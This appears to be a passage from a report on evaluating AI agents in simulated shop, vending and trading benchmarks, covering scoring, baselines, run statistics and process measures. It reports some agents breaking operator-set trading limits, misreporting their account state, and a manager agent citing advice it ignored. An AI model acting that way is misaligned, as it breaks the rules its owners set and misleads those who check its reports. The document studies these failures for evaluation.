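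*MerchantBench* instead adds up the money only after every order has settled. Its shops hold no stock, because the supplier ships each order directly to the customer. The simulation accepts no new orders after day 365, but it lets open ones run until the customer has paid, cancelled or claimed a refund. An agent therefore gains nothing by selling unreliable goods in the last week and leaving the refunds for later.

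When all models start with the same sum, percentage return and profit rank them in the same order. Percentage return is more useful for comparing runs with different starting sums, but only if profit grows in proportion to capital. In *AutoVend*, GPT-6.1 Sol multiplied its 40,000 yuan almost eightfold. It would not have made twice as much with 80,000 yuan, because its 20 machines can serve only a limited number of customers.

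The way evaluators average runs can also change which model ranks higher. Andon Labs' leaderboard offers both an arithmetic mean and a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A model that earns $2,000 in one run and $18,000 in another has an arithmetic mean of $10,000 and a geometric mean of $6,000. A model that earns $8,000 in both runs has a mean of $8,000 either way, so it ranks higher only on the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean suits an owner with many shops, whose good and bad results balance out. The geometric mean better suits an owner with one shop, although a single run that ends with nothing reduces it to zero.

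*Drawdown* is the largest fall from a peak, as a percentage of that peak. A portfolio that grows from $100,000 to $120,000, drops to $90,000 and ends at $110,000 has a return of 10 percent and a drawdown of 25 percent. For a shop, evaluators should calculate drawdown from net assets, since a large order of stock reduces cash without making the business poorer.

An agent can achieve a low drawdown just by staying out of the market. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep half its money in cash, its drawdown shrank by 18.4 percentage points, but its choice of stocks did not improve. Any report of an agent's drawdown should therefore include the average share of its money that was invested.

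*AutoVend*'s models rank differently on the last measure, growth per dollar of inference. The inference costs in this table are approximate, calculated from the other two columns and each agent's starting balance of 40,000 yuan.

| Model | Final net assets, yuan | Growth per dollar of inference, yuan | Inference cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 1,117 | $241 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 7,023 | $15 |
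| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 31,010 | $3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 3,235 | $19 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 1,920 | $27 |

GPT-6.1 Sol falls from first to last, but an owner with one set of machines should still choose it. It earned about 175,000 yuan more than DeepSeek and cost about $238 more to run, which is less than 1,700 yuan at roughly 7 yuan to the dollar. DeepSeek's better ratio would matter to an owner who could open another 20-machine network for every few dollars saved, but no owner can do that. For a single business, profit after inference costs is the better measure.

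An agent can also score well on a ratio by doing too little. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the most gross profit per yuan of stock, 5.9 percent a day, largely because it kept so little stock. On an average day, a quarter of its machines were completely empty.

### Baselines that take little work

The least demanding baseline is an agent that does nothing. In *AutoVend*, daily fees would reduce its starting 40,000 yuan to 25,600, and all 15 runs ended above 40,000. Doing nothing is also very easy to beat in *Vending-Bench 2*, but it would have won Andon Labs' trial with real businesses, where no daily fee applied.

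The next step up is a baseline that chooses at random. For a fair comparison, it has to be as active as the agent. The random baseline in Arora and Malpani's prediction-market test came out ahead mostly because it traded less. Wang avoids this problem by copying the agent's trades, keeping the day and direction of each one but replacing the stock with a random one from the same sector.

Buying and holding is harder to beat in a rising market, and the evaluator has to choose which assets the baseline holds. In Wang's replay of 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned 25.4 percent. That beat the S&P 500 fund's 17.2 percent but fell far short of the 40.1 percent from holding all 56 stocks in equal amounts. The equal-weight portfolio is the fairer comparison because its companies were chosen with the same hindsight as the agent's.

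### A restocking rule that beat four of five models

*AutoVend*'s rule-based baseline is a stronger test because it makes the same decisions as the agents, using only information that they can also see. It decides how much to stock with the newsvendor model. One unit too few costs the profit on a lost sale, *cᵤ*. One unit too many costs *cₒ* in storage and spoilage. The most profitable stock level covers all demand with probability

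cᵤ / (cᵤ + cₒ),

which is called the *critical ratio*. The following example uses *AutoVend*'s storage charge and delivery time with illustrative figures for one drink.

1. The drink costs 2.60 yuan and sells for 4 yuan, so a lost sale costs 1.40 yuan.
2. A leftover can usually sells the following week. Storing it until then costs 0.21 yuan. If 5 percent of leftover cans expire, spoilage adds 0.13 yuan on average, for a total of 0.34 yuan.
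3. The critical ratio is 1.40 / (1.40 + 0.34), or 0.80.
4. Customers want 5 cans a day on average, with a standard deviation of 4. If the program orders once a week and delivery takes three days, each order has to last until the next one arrives, ten days in all. Over ten days, average demand is 50 cans, with a standard deviation of 4 × √10, or 12.6.
5. If demand follows a bell curve, 61 cans are enough in 80 percent of such periods. With 20 cans in stock and 15 on the way, the program orders 26.

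If every leftover can were thrown away instead, *cₒ* would be 2.60 yuan and the ratio 0.35. The target would then be 45 cans, below average demand, because running out would cost less per can than throwing cans away.

The program estimates demand and its variability from the previous 30 days and restocks the machines weekly. It keeps the products that sell and sets prices by trying small changes and watching gross profit. It finished with 210,970 yuan. Only GPT-6.1 Sol did better, in all three of its runs. None of the 12 runs by the other four models reached the program's result. GLM-5.3-Flash made 63 percent of the program's profit and Kimi K3 made 30 percent.

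The comparison slightly favors the rule, because the team that wrote it also wrote the demand formula and knew, for example, that cautious price trials would work in this world. But inventory planners have used such rules since the 1950s, and a shop owner could install one at almost no cost. An agent that earns less than the rule is therefore hard to justify, even if it makes a profit.

Beating a "rule-based" baseline means little unless the evaluator describes the rule, because the term covers programs of very different quality. In *MerchantBench*, the rule-based program drops any product that has not sold for a week or whose supplier has a problem, and replaces it with one from the daily market report. It finished with 24,480 yuan, and 10 of the 16 combinations of model and harness beat it, two of them by about 500 yuan or less.

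Evaluators can also make a baseline too strong by trying several rules and quoting the best one. Wang ran five textbook trading rules and reports that one of them, trend following, made more money than every agent. It returned 19.0 percent in 2026 and 67.4 percent in 2020, more than any model in either year. But it lost 5.9 percent in 2022, when five of the six models did better on average. The other four rules all trailed the index fund in 2026, and someone who had to pick one rule in advance might well have picked one of those.

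### People and perfect information

The best agent in *MerchantBench*, Qwen3.7-Max in the Hermes harness, finished with an average of 59,460 yuan, which is 27.3 percent of the 217,610 yuan that three human players averaged. None of the three had run an online shop before. Each played one simulated year through a dashboard over five calendar days, and they handled almost five times as many orders as the agent did.

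Three people are too few to show what people in general can do, but a gap this large is unlikely to be luck. The 27.3 percent figure may overstate the agents' performance because it uses the highest of 16 averages, and that average comes from three runs that differed widely, with a standard deviation of 55 percent of the mean. On the other hand, the models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and the developers of several have since released stronger ones.

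Human results also depend on the conditions. A participant who earns a share of the final balance will probably try harder than a volunteer, and people usually do better on a second attempt. Evaluators should describe their participants as carefully as they describe an agent's harness.

The most demanding baseline is a strategy that uses the simulation's hidden rules. Its designers have to decide whether to also give it each day's random outcomes in advance. Suppose a shop sells the same drink, demand each day is equally likely to be 10 or 30 cans, and the shop throws away unsold cans every night. An owner who knows these odds should stock 10 cans and earn 14 yuan a day. An owner who also knew each day's demand that morning would earn 28 yuan a day on average. An agent that earned 14 yuan a day would score 100 percent against the first owner and 50 percent against the second. The first comparison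 is fairer, since no agent can foresee a random draw.

The best possible result for a whole business is hard to calculate, so teams approximate it. Shi and colleagues compare each agent's choice of products with a reference mix, which scores 1. Their own rule-based program scored 1.034, so the reference is not the best possible mix. Andon Labs' estimate for *Vending-Bench 2* is about $63,000. Epoch AI treats this figure as the level of a skilled person, but it is a calculation, not a result anyone achieved.

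### What the ± on a leaderboard means

Andon Labs' September 2026 leaderboard lists balances of $11,182 ± $2,094 for Claude Opus 5 and $10,937 ± $1,181 for Claude Opus 4.7. It describes them as averages over five runs but doesn't define the ±.

The number could be a *standard deviation*, which describes how much individual runs vary, or a *standard error*, which describes how far the average may be from the model's true average. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so with five runs it is less than half as large. If the number is a standard error, the runs therefore vary much more than if the same number were a standard deviation.

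Suppose an evaluator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap *d* between two models, at the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. If the models' standard deviations are *s₁* and *s₂*, each needs about

n = 7.85 × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

runs. The gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is $245. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the formula gives 7.85 × (2,094² + 1,181²) / 245², or about 750 runs of each model. If they are standard errors, the variances are five times as large, and so is the number of runs.

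| | If ± is a standard deviation | If ± is a standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of each model to separate Opus 5 from Opus 4.7 | About 750 | About 3,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra's lead over Opus 5, 95% interval | $1,800 to $6,900 | −$1,400 to $10,100 |
| GPT-6 Astra's lead over Opus 4.7, 95% interval | $2,900 to $6,200 | $900 to $8,300 |

A difference of 2 percent is too small to justify running 750 simulated years to settle it. For practical purposes, the two Claude models are tied on either reading.

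For GPT-6 Astra, the definition of ± matters much more. Its average of $15,515 is $4,333 above Opus 5's. If the ± is a standard deviation, the lead is very unlikely to be luck. If it is a standard error, the interval for the difference includes zero, and five runs cannot establish that Astra is better than Opus 5. Astra would still be clearly ahead of Opus 4.7, which came third, because Opus 5's results varied more than Opus 4.7's, making its true average less certain.

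The only clue to the figure's meaning is Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* page, which takes its results from another Andon Labs leaderboard and refers to the standard error of each score. The figure here is therefore more likely to be a standard error too, but this is not certain. Until Andon Labs defines it, the cautious conclusion is that Astra probably leads, and that confirming this would take about a dozen runs of each model. The leaderboard also has 63 models, and the highest of 63 noisy averages is likely to be partly due to good luck.

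*AutoVend* labels its spread as a standard deviation over three runs, so readers can check its ranking. GPT-6.1 Sol leads GLM-5.3-Flash by about seven times the standard error of the difference, so its first place is secure. The gaps between GLM and DeepSeek and between Sonnet and Kimi are each less than one standard error, so either pair could easily swap places in a new set of runs.

### How many runs to do

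An evaluator can roughly estimate the spread of a model's results from a few trial runs. The table shows about how many runs of each model the evaluator then needs for the same 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. These numbers are for two models that have the same spread and whose results follow a bell curve.

| Standard deviation, as a share of the average | To detect a 10% gap | To detect a 25% gap | To detect a 50% gap |
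|---|---|---|---|
| 11%, as for GPT-6.1 Sol in *AutoVend* | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| 25% | 100 | 17 | 6 |
| 45%, about that of Kimi K3 in *AutoVend* | 320 | 52 | 14 |

Three to five runs, the usual number, are enough to tell a good model from a poor one, but not to tell two good models apart. Before testing, evaluators should decide the smallest difference in performance that would change their choice of model. If a 10 percent difference in profit would not change it, they have no reason to pay for enough runs to detect a difference that small.

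Evaluators also need to know where the variation comes from. *AutoVend*'s rule-based program always makes the same decision in the same situation, and its result varied by only 1.1 percent across three seeds. The agents' results varied by 11 to 46 percent even though they all played the same seed. Most of that variation probably comes from the models' own choices, so an evaluator would learn more from repeating runs than from adding seeds. A single seed can still favour one model's habits, so using two or three is an easy precaution.

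If one run in five ends in bankruptcy, the average result describes neither the successful runs nor the failed one. Publishing every run's result solves this problem and takes one line per model.

### Splitting a return into exposure and alpha

More runs don't average out luck that all the runs share, such as a rally in stocks the agent bought in every run. Finance researchers account for this by estimating how much of a return came from exposure to the market or to a style of stock, and they call the rest alpha.

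They do it with a regression on daily returns. Wang uses four factors:

r − f = α + β₁M + β₂S + β₃G + β₄P + e

Here *r* is the agent's return on a given day, and *f* is the return on Treasury bills, short-term government debt used to represent cash.

- *M* is the return of the S&P 500 fund minus that of Treasury bills.
- *S* is the return of small companies minus that of the S&P 500 fund.
- *G* is the return of the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by growth companies, minus that of the S&P 500 fund.
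- *P* is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers, known as momentum.

Each *β*, or beta, measures how strongly the agent's return moved with that factor. Alpha is the average daily return that the factors don't explain, usually converted to a yearly figure. The last term, *e*, is the part of a day's return that neither alpha nor the factors explain.

Suppose an agent earns 11 percent in a year when Treasury bills pay 4 percent and the market returns 14 percent. Its market beta is 0.6 because it kept about 40 percent in cash. It also leaned towards growth stocks, which beat the market by 5 points, and its growth beta is 0.3. For simplicity, the market beta is the same in both calculations.

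| | Market factor only | Market and growth factors |
|---|---|---|
| Return above Treasury bills | 7.0 points | 7.0 points |
| Market exposure, 0.6 × 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Growth exposure, 0.3 × 5 | | 1.5 |
| Alpha | +1.0 | −0.5 |

The agent seems slightly skilled until the evaluator accounts for its tilt toward growth stocks. Alpha therefore depends on which factors the evaluator includes, so the evaluator has to list them in the report. An owner could have bought the same exposure through cheap index funds, so paying a fee for the agent makes sense only if alpha is positive.

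Alpha is also hard to measure. In Wang's runs, its standard error was typically 7.2 percentage points a year, so a single run would need an alpha of about 14 percent to be statistically significant. Very few professional fund managers come close to that. A year is too short to judge one run, so the evaluator has to combine many runs and several markets.

### What 91 trading runs found

Wang did this with rta-bench-1, the replay of US stocks in 2020, 2022 and 2026. The 91 runs covered six models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the very small Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives averages from the runs with hidden names. All figures except the betas are percentages, and alpha is per year.

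| Model | Runs per period | 2026 return | 2026 market beta | 2026 alpha | 2022 return | 2022 market beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | +8.1 | 0.59 | +1.8 | +0.4 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | +7.8 | 0.35 | +3.5 | −3.7 | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | +7.2 | 0.59 | −1.2 | −5.3 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 | +6.3 | 0.70 | −1.6 | −8.4 | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | +2.4 | 0.23 | −3.2 | +1.4 | 0.01 |
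| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | −0.6 | 0.19 | −8.7 | −1.6 | 0.25 |
| S&P 500 fund | | +12.1 | | | −18.6 | |

In 2022 every model beat the index fund by a wide margin. The betas suggest that this was because the agents held far less stock than the fund, rather than because of skill. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the best return of the six models that year, with a market beta of almost zero and an alpha of zero. Holding so little stock hurt the agents' returns in 2026, when the market rose.

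None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, though luck alone would produce four or five on average at the 5 percent threshold. Single runs are weak evidence, so the average alpha is more informative. It was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to +0.1. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78 percent of the return. Wang calculates this share from the absolute sizes of the parts, so that gains and losses do not cancel out. Zhu and colleagues split agents' returns on Chinese stocks and also found mostly market and style exposure.

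Bad timing probably explains part of the negative alpha. At the market's peak in February 2020, the agents had 69 percent of their money in stocks on average. They had 14 percent in stocks at the market's low in March, and only 42 percent by the end of June, after most of the recovery.

When the same model was run twice over the same period with different seeds, its returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The best and worst models' average returns in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. When Wang repeated runs with the same seed, the results still differed by 5.4 points. The seed fixes only the codes that hide the stocks' names, so it doesn't control the model's own randomness, though small changes to the software may also have contributed to the difference. An average gap of 5.2 points implies that a model's returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points.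 Separating two models whose true returns are 2 points apart would take more than 80 runs of each, and the result would apply only to that one period.

Wang also scored each decision within a run. Across 9,101 purchases and sales, the agent's choice beat the S&P 500 fund over the next five trading days exactly half the time. Over 20 days, the stocks that agents bought beat the fund by 1.01 percent, but the stocks they sold also beat it by 0.94 percent, so the lead on purchases does not indicate skill. Nearly everything on the list did well because the companies were chosen with hindsight.

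Comparing the agents' choices with random ones from the same list removes this bias, and by this measure their stock picking was no better than chance. Wang replaced the stock in every decision with a random one from the same sector, repeated this 1,000 times, and ranked the real decisions among the random ones. An agent without skill would average the 50th percentile. The agents averaged the 54th, with seven runs in the top 5 percent and six in the bottom 5 percent. When Wang replaced whole portfolios in the same way, the agents averaged the 48th percentile.

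News did not measurably help them either. The five models that traded regularly preferred stocks with good news, so Wang had two of them trade without headlines. Over 18 pairs of runs, their returns changed by −0.3 points, with a margin of error from −3.4 to +2.7. Headlines about the wrong companies changed their returns by −2.2 points, with a margin of error that also included zero.

These results are strong evidence about small and mid-size models that trade the world's most closely watched stocks once a week, without tools or long-term memory. Wang concludes more broadly that any agent reading only public prices and news is unlikely to earn returns beyond what its exposures explain. That is a reasonable starting assumption, since most human fund managers do not do so either. But the test did not include the strongest models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, or agents that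 do their own research.

### What to report

A reader can judge a result from a business or trading test only if the evaluator publishes at least the following.

- **The score's definition.** It should state how the score treats unsold stock, money owed and late refunds, and whether the agent knew the end date.
- **Every run's final result.** The evaluator should mark bankruptcies and say whether any ± is a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval.
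- **What varied between runs.** This could be the seed, the market period or only the model's own output.
- **The result of doing nothing and of a simple program.** Both should face the same costs as the agent, and the program's code should be public. If the evaluator tried several programs, the report should include them all.
- **Details of any human baseline.** These include how many people took part, how the evaluator recruited and paid them, their experience, and how much practice and time they had.
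- **Inference cost per run.** Profit should appear both before and after this cost.
- **The largest fall in net assets.** For a portfolio, the average share of money invested belongs next to it.
- **For trading, the betas and alpha.** The report should name the factors, give alpha's standard error and compare the agent's decisions with random ones from the same list of stocks.
- **The number of comparisons.** A winner chosen from 60 combinations of model, harness and instructions needs stronger evidence than a winner chosen from two.

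## Finding out why an agent succeeded or failed

When Zhao and colleagues had models trade under the same written rules in spring 2026, GPT-5.4 made 5.74 percent and DeepSeek-V3.2 made 5.77 percent. GPT-5.4 broke at least one strict rule in 32 percent of its decision rounds, compared with 12 percent for DeepSeek. Anyone who had set those rules would prefer DeepSeek, but they couldn't tell from the returns alone which model had broken the rules more often.

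An agent running an online shop can end the year with ¥400,000 because it bargained hard, sold many goods despite overpaying for them, or was lucky. Evaluators tell these cases apart with *process measures*, which use the agent's record of actions to score how it worked.

### Five versions of each agent

During the month-long *LIVEMACE* trial, each of the five models managed several separate accounts, each with $10,000 of pretend money. In the basic version, the agent had ten fixed tools. The other versions each added something:

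- **Tools:** the agent could search a catalogue of 305 tools and use what it found.
- **Memory:** it could save lessons and look them up in later rounds.
- **Rules:** it had to obey hard limits, such as holding at most 15 percent of the account in one asset, and explain how it had checked them.
- **Teamwork:** a manager agent consulted specialists, and another agent placed the orders.

The table shows the total returns in percent. The dashes mark two accounts that Zhao and colleagues excluded after faults.

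| Model | Basic | Tools | Memory | Rules | Teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.12 | 7.09 | 1.78 | 5.77 | 3.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.46 | – | 2.14 | 3.50 | 6.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 | 5.73 | 1.99 | 5.74 | 5.90 |
| Grok 4.20 | −2.07 | 7.79 | 0.84 | 3.09 | – |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.83 | 2.55 | 0.33 | 4.42 | 2.44 |

No version worked best for every model. Qwen3-Max had the best result in the basic version and the worst with memory. But each combination ran only once, on one account for one month, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from memory and how much from luck.

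Zhao and colleagues also gave each added feature a process score between 0 and 1. They ranked the models every day by total return and separately by process score, and counted how often two models swapped places.

| Version | Swaps in the return ranking | Swaps in the process ranking | Highest process score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 21 | 0 | GPT-5.4 |
| Memory | 19 | 5 | Grok 4.20 |
| Rules | 19 | 8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
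| Teamwork | 29 | 2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |

The records also show that agents don't always use the features they have. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but saved only one lesson, a warning against buying when prices are near a recent high. Gemini saved 93 lessons but had the lowest score for using them.

### Steady scores and valid scores

The process rankings are much steadier than the return rankings. Both rankings use all the evidence since the first day, so the difference suggests the models have consistent habits, but that their returns depend heavily on which days the market rose.

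A steady score can still measure the wrong thing. Ranking models by the average length of their replies would probably give very steady results, but it wouldn't measure trading skill. A score is valid only if it reflects the ability it is meant to measure, and an evaluator has to show that separately from showing that the score is steady.

The returns do not support the validity of the tool score. The tools version of Grok earned 9.9 points more than its basic version. The gain was 7.2 points for DeepSeek and 2.3 for GPT-5.4, while Qwen's tools version earned 4.3 points less than its basic version. The tool scores are in almost the opposite order, with GPT-5.4 at 0.89, Qwen at 0.86, DeepSeek at 0.79, and Grok at 0.76. With only four models, an order this close to a full reversal would occur by chance one time in six. Zhao and colleagues conclude that returns are a poor guide to capability.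 They may be right, but the same mismatch would appear if the tool score rewarded tidy habits that do not affect trading.

Individual decisions can reveal more than scores. The teamwork score is high when the manager consults many specialists and cites their evidence. On May 11, Qwen's manager consulted all the specialists that count towards the score. One advised entering at half the planned size and with less borrowing. The manager cited this advice but ignored it, opening both positions at the original level of borrowing. The round scored a perfect 1. On April 16, GPT-5.4's manager asked one specialist, got a clear answer, acted on it, and scored 0.25. The teamwork score therefore measures how widely a manager consults, and is of little use for judging whether the advice changes the decision.

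The lessons that agents saved in memory, such as "wait for confirmation," may have reduced their losses simply by keeping them out of the market. All five models lost less in their worst hours when they had memory. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence of better risk control, but holding cash also keeps drawdown low. DeepSeek's account with memory never fell more than 0.13 percent from its peak, and in one episode in May it kept $9,330 of its roughly $10,000 in cash.

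Because of this caution, Qwen earned less with memory than without it in early May. The version without memory bought Solana, a cryptocurrency that was rising, and its account grew from $10,504 to $10,758 in about four days. The version with memory kept retrieving lessons about holding on and taking profits early, so it stayed in Ether and gained $31.

### Letting a model do the marking

Programs can count trades and rule breaches, but they cannot easily check whether an agent's reasoning follows from its evidence. Evaluators often use a *model judge* for this, which is a language model that grades the agent's record against written criteria, as in PaperBench.

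In *LIVEMACE*, just over half of the tool score comes from a model judge, and the memory-use score comes entirely from three model judges. Programs calculate the main scores for rules and teamwork. The tool judge marks the agent out of ten on choosing relevant tools, using them efficiently, gathering enough information and reasoning faithfully from what the tools returned.

Zhao and colleagues had a second model score the same 680 tool-use records. Both judges ranked the four agents in the same order. Their scores were within one point of each other in 96 percent of cases on whether the agent had gathered enough information, but in only 69 percent on whether it had used its tools efficiently. Efficiency is harder to define, because a judge has to decide which calls in a long record were unnecessary.

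The judges also differed in how high they marked. For Gemini's use of memory, the GPT judge gave 0.34 and the Qwen judge 0.67, though all three judges put Gemini last and Grok first. Judges like these can compare agents, but a fixed pass mark would mean little because replacing the judge could change which agents pass.

The three memory judges were GPT-5.4, Qwen3-Max and a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, so each marked its own model's work along with the others', which risks favouritism. There is no clear sign of it here, since none of the three ranked its own model higher than both of the other judges did.

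Judges can agree and still be wrong, since models can share a mistake. One safeguard is to compare their scores with human ones, as OpenAI did for PaperBench. Another is to give the judge facts to check the agent's explanation against. On April 19, DeepSeek wrongly reported that two of its holdings had passed the 15 percent limit. It listed the relevant rules correctly and sold some of each holding to repair the supposed breach. The explanation was well organised, and a judge that saw nothing else might have given it full marks. Zhao and colleagues also gave the judge the account's true state and the results of a rule-checking program, and the judge scored the round 0.2.

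DeepSeek's behaviour on May 2 shows why both methods are useful. The model made several trades that broke no rules, so the program gave it full marks. But DeepSeek never mentioned a rule during the round, and the judge gave it 0.1 for its explanation. The program is enough for an owner who only wants the limits respected, but an owner who has to show a regulator how each decision was made also needs the explanation.

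### A profile instead of a rank

Fan and colleagues apply the same idea to a business. Besides measuring final assets, they score each of their 18 models on six aspects of running the shops. The table shows five of these scores for five models.

| Model | Final assets, thousand yuan | Bargaining range won | Purchases from fraudulent suppliers | Largest fall in assets, as a share of peak | Profit per tool call | Repeat-order ratio |
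|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 67% | 18.5% | 28% | ¥363 | 1.22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 805 | 77% | 3.5% | 14% | ¥479 | 1.57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 416 | 71% | 6.1% | 24% | ¥173 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259 | 81% | 0.1% | 19% | ¥156 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1 | 63% | 20.1% | 98% | −¥92 | 1.86 |

The bargaining range runs from the reference price down to the supplier's hidden floor, and an agent that accepts the first quote gets about half of it. The repeat-order ratio measures learning, and lower is better.

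GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most but ranked 16th on avoiding fraud. About 26 percent of the suppliers are fraudulent, and Sol avoided them only somewhat better than an agent choosing at random would. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, yet it made about an eighth of Sol's profit.

Sol could afford its mistakes partly because it rarely loses the whole payment when it buys from a fraudulent supplier. Even the suppliers that deliver too little send 60 to 70 percent of the order. Sol's developers can therefore use the profile to see where Sol loses money, but not how much they would gain by correcting the mistakes.

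Looking at contacts and orders separately helps evaluators find where the mistake happens. No model avoided contacting fraudulent suppliers, but Opus 4.7 ordered from only 4 percent of those it contacted, while Sol ordered from 32 percent. The models differ in what they do after the first message, though a better way of choosing whom to contact would help.

The fraud ranking is less precise than "16th of 18" suggests. A few large orders determine a model's fraud share, so for 15 of the 18 models the standard deviation across five runs is larger than the average. The models' scores also overlap. Ranking the models by profit per tool call instead of final assets moves them by less than one place on average, so the profit-per-call column adds little information.

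*AutoVend* has a similar mismatch. GPT-6.1 Sol finished far ahead of the other models, but Shi and colleagues estimate that its prices cost it 30 yuan of profit per machine per day, compared with 1 to 4 yuan for the others. That is about 109,000 yuan over 20 machines and 180 days. The estimate depends on the simulation's price sensitivity, which is untested.

### Comparing real order with shuffled order

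If an agent learns from experience, it should use the best price it has won from a supplier as the starting point for the next order. Fan and colleagues test this on 8,647 repeat purchases of the same product from the same honest supplier. For each one, they calculate how much more the agent paid than its best earlier price, counting a new low as zero.

This figure alone would unfairly penalize an agent whose prices vary a lot for other reasons. Fan and colleagues therefore shuffle the order of each set of prices 400 times and calculate the average overpayment across the shuffles. The repeat-order ratio is the actual overpayment divided by this average.

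If an agent buys a product three times, at ¥100, ¥110 and ¥120, its average overpayment across the six possible orders is ¥8.33 per repeat purchase.

| Order of prices | Overpayment on second and third purchases | Average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¥120, ¥110, ¥100 | ¥0, ¥0 | ¥0 | 0 |
| ¥110, ¥120, ¥100 | ¥10, ¥0 | ¥5 | 0.6 |
| ¥110, ¥100, ¥120 | ¥0, ¥20 | ¥10 | 1.2 |
| ¥100, ¥110, ¥120 | ¥10, ¥20 | ¥15 | 1.8 |

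The agent pays ¥330 in every row. A ratio near 1 means that the prices look randomly ordered, and a ratio above 1 means that they tended to rise.

Sixteen of the 18 models had a ratio above 1, and for 15 of them the rise was too large to put down to chance. The other two had ratios below 1. Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratio of 0.92 could be due to chance, so only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, at 0.83, clearly improved on its own earlier prices.

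A better ratio does not mean lower prices. Claude Fable 5 has a ratio of 1.57, but its prices varied so little that it overpaid by only about 4 percent of the bargaining range per repeat order, compared with about 7 percent for Qwen3.8-Max-Preview. Fable also won more of the range overall. An agent that bargains close to the supplier's limit on its first order has little room to improve on later ones.

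Fan and colleagues, whose team develops Qwen, also compared bargaining in the first and second halves of each run. By that measure, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview barely changed, and Opus 4.7 improved slightly more. They ranked learning by the repeat-order ratio instead because it separates more pairs of models. This suggests that the ratio is precise, but does not show that it measures learning better.

The ratio also does not show why prices rose. The harness may have removed the message containing the earlier price, the agent may not have saved the price in its notes, or the agent may have had the price and not used it. The final prices look the same in each case, but the causes need different fixes.

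### Failures in the records

An agent's full record can narrow down why it succeeded or failed. Some failures that researchers found in early 2025 still occur in 2026 models, usually in a milder form.

**Agents can act on false beliefs about their stock.** In one run of the first *Vending-Bench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent its sub-agent to stock goods that had not yet arrived. Kimi K3 made a similar mistake on day 170 of an *AutoVend* run. It saw that its warehouse held 4,701 units in total and tried to send goods to seven sites, but the simulation rejected all 49 transfers because the warehouse had too few of those particular products. The agent then ended the day to wait for an order that was still on its way.

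**Breakdown loops.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered far less well in 2025. After it failed to restock, it declared the business closed, which the simulation does not allow, and reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's context window filled up.

Lasting breakdowns now seem rare in business simulations. None of the 90 runs of *E-Commerce Bench* stopped because an agent was stuck. But Grok 4.20 had a similar breakdown in *LIVEMACE*, where a single reply contained 1,363 requests for essentially the same tool. The problem kept returning, and Zhao and colleagues excluded Grok's teamwork account because its record was incomplete. They had good reason to leave it out of the average return, but it should still be listed as a failure in a results table, since an owner would count it as one. Gemini's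 account was also excluded, but the fault there was in the test. The platform showed Gemini its old holdings after a trade, so it repeated the trade several times.

**Repeated impossible requests.** On day 163 of an *AutoVend* run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of several sites when only three units were left. After the rejection, it sent those three to one site. Five days later, it made the same four impossible requests and fixed them the same way. It could correct the error within a day but did not use that correction to avoid repeating the error later.

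**Needless paid visits.** In another run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to visit a campus machine on day 125 and another 35 yuan to return on day 126. The machine had earned 5.14 yuan of gross profit in between, and the agent added four units on the second visit.

GPT-5.4 broke the 15 percent limit in *LIVEMACE* because of an arithmetic error. On May 5, it noted that Solana made up about 13.66 percent of its account and wrote that "adding $600 keeps SOL below the 15% cap." The account held about $10,000, so the order added roughly 6 percentage points and raised the holding to 19.44 percent. Two hours later, the agent placed a $900 order that took the holding to 28 percent. A tool that calculates the new share before each order might help, but telling the agent to respect the limit would not, because it was already trying to.

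**Gradual inactivity.** In the *MerchantBench* simulation, agents failed by doing less and less as the year went on. Slower growth alone does not prove inactivity. In 13 of 15 *AutoVend* runs, assets grew more slowly late than early on. DeepSeek's gross profit rose, but higher storage and visiting costs offset most of the increase. An evaluator has to count the agent's decisions week by week to tell inactivity from rising costs.

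The cause of a failure can also occur months before its effects appear. In one *E-Commerce Bench* run, Qwen3.5-Plus went bankrupt on May 11. It had opened four stores on January 1 and spent about three fifths of its money on stock that month. It sold only 1,428 units in 130 days, and more than 1,500 were still in the warehouse at the start of May. Someone who read only the records for May would see storage charges of more than ¥420 a day and an empty bank account, and might conclude that storage was the problem.

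Judging a decision also requires checking what the agent knew when it made it. In August, GPT-5.5 reordered smartphones from a fraudulent supplier because the previous batch had a "clean return history". None of the four units sold had come back by then, but returns take three to seven days to arrive, and ten days later half of the units sold from that batch were coming back. Given what the agent knew at the time, its mistake was to treat four recent sales as enough evidence, though it may look gullible in hindsight.

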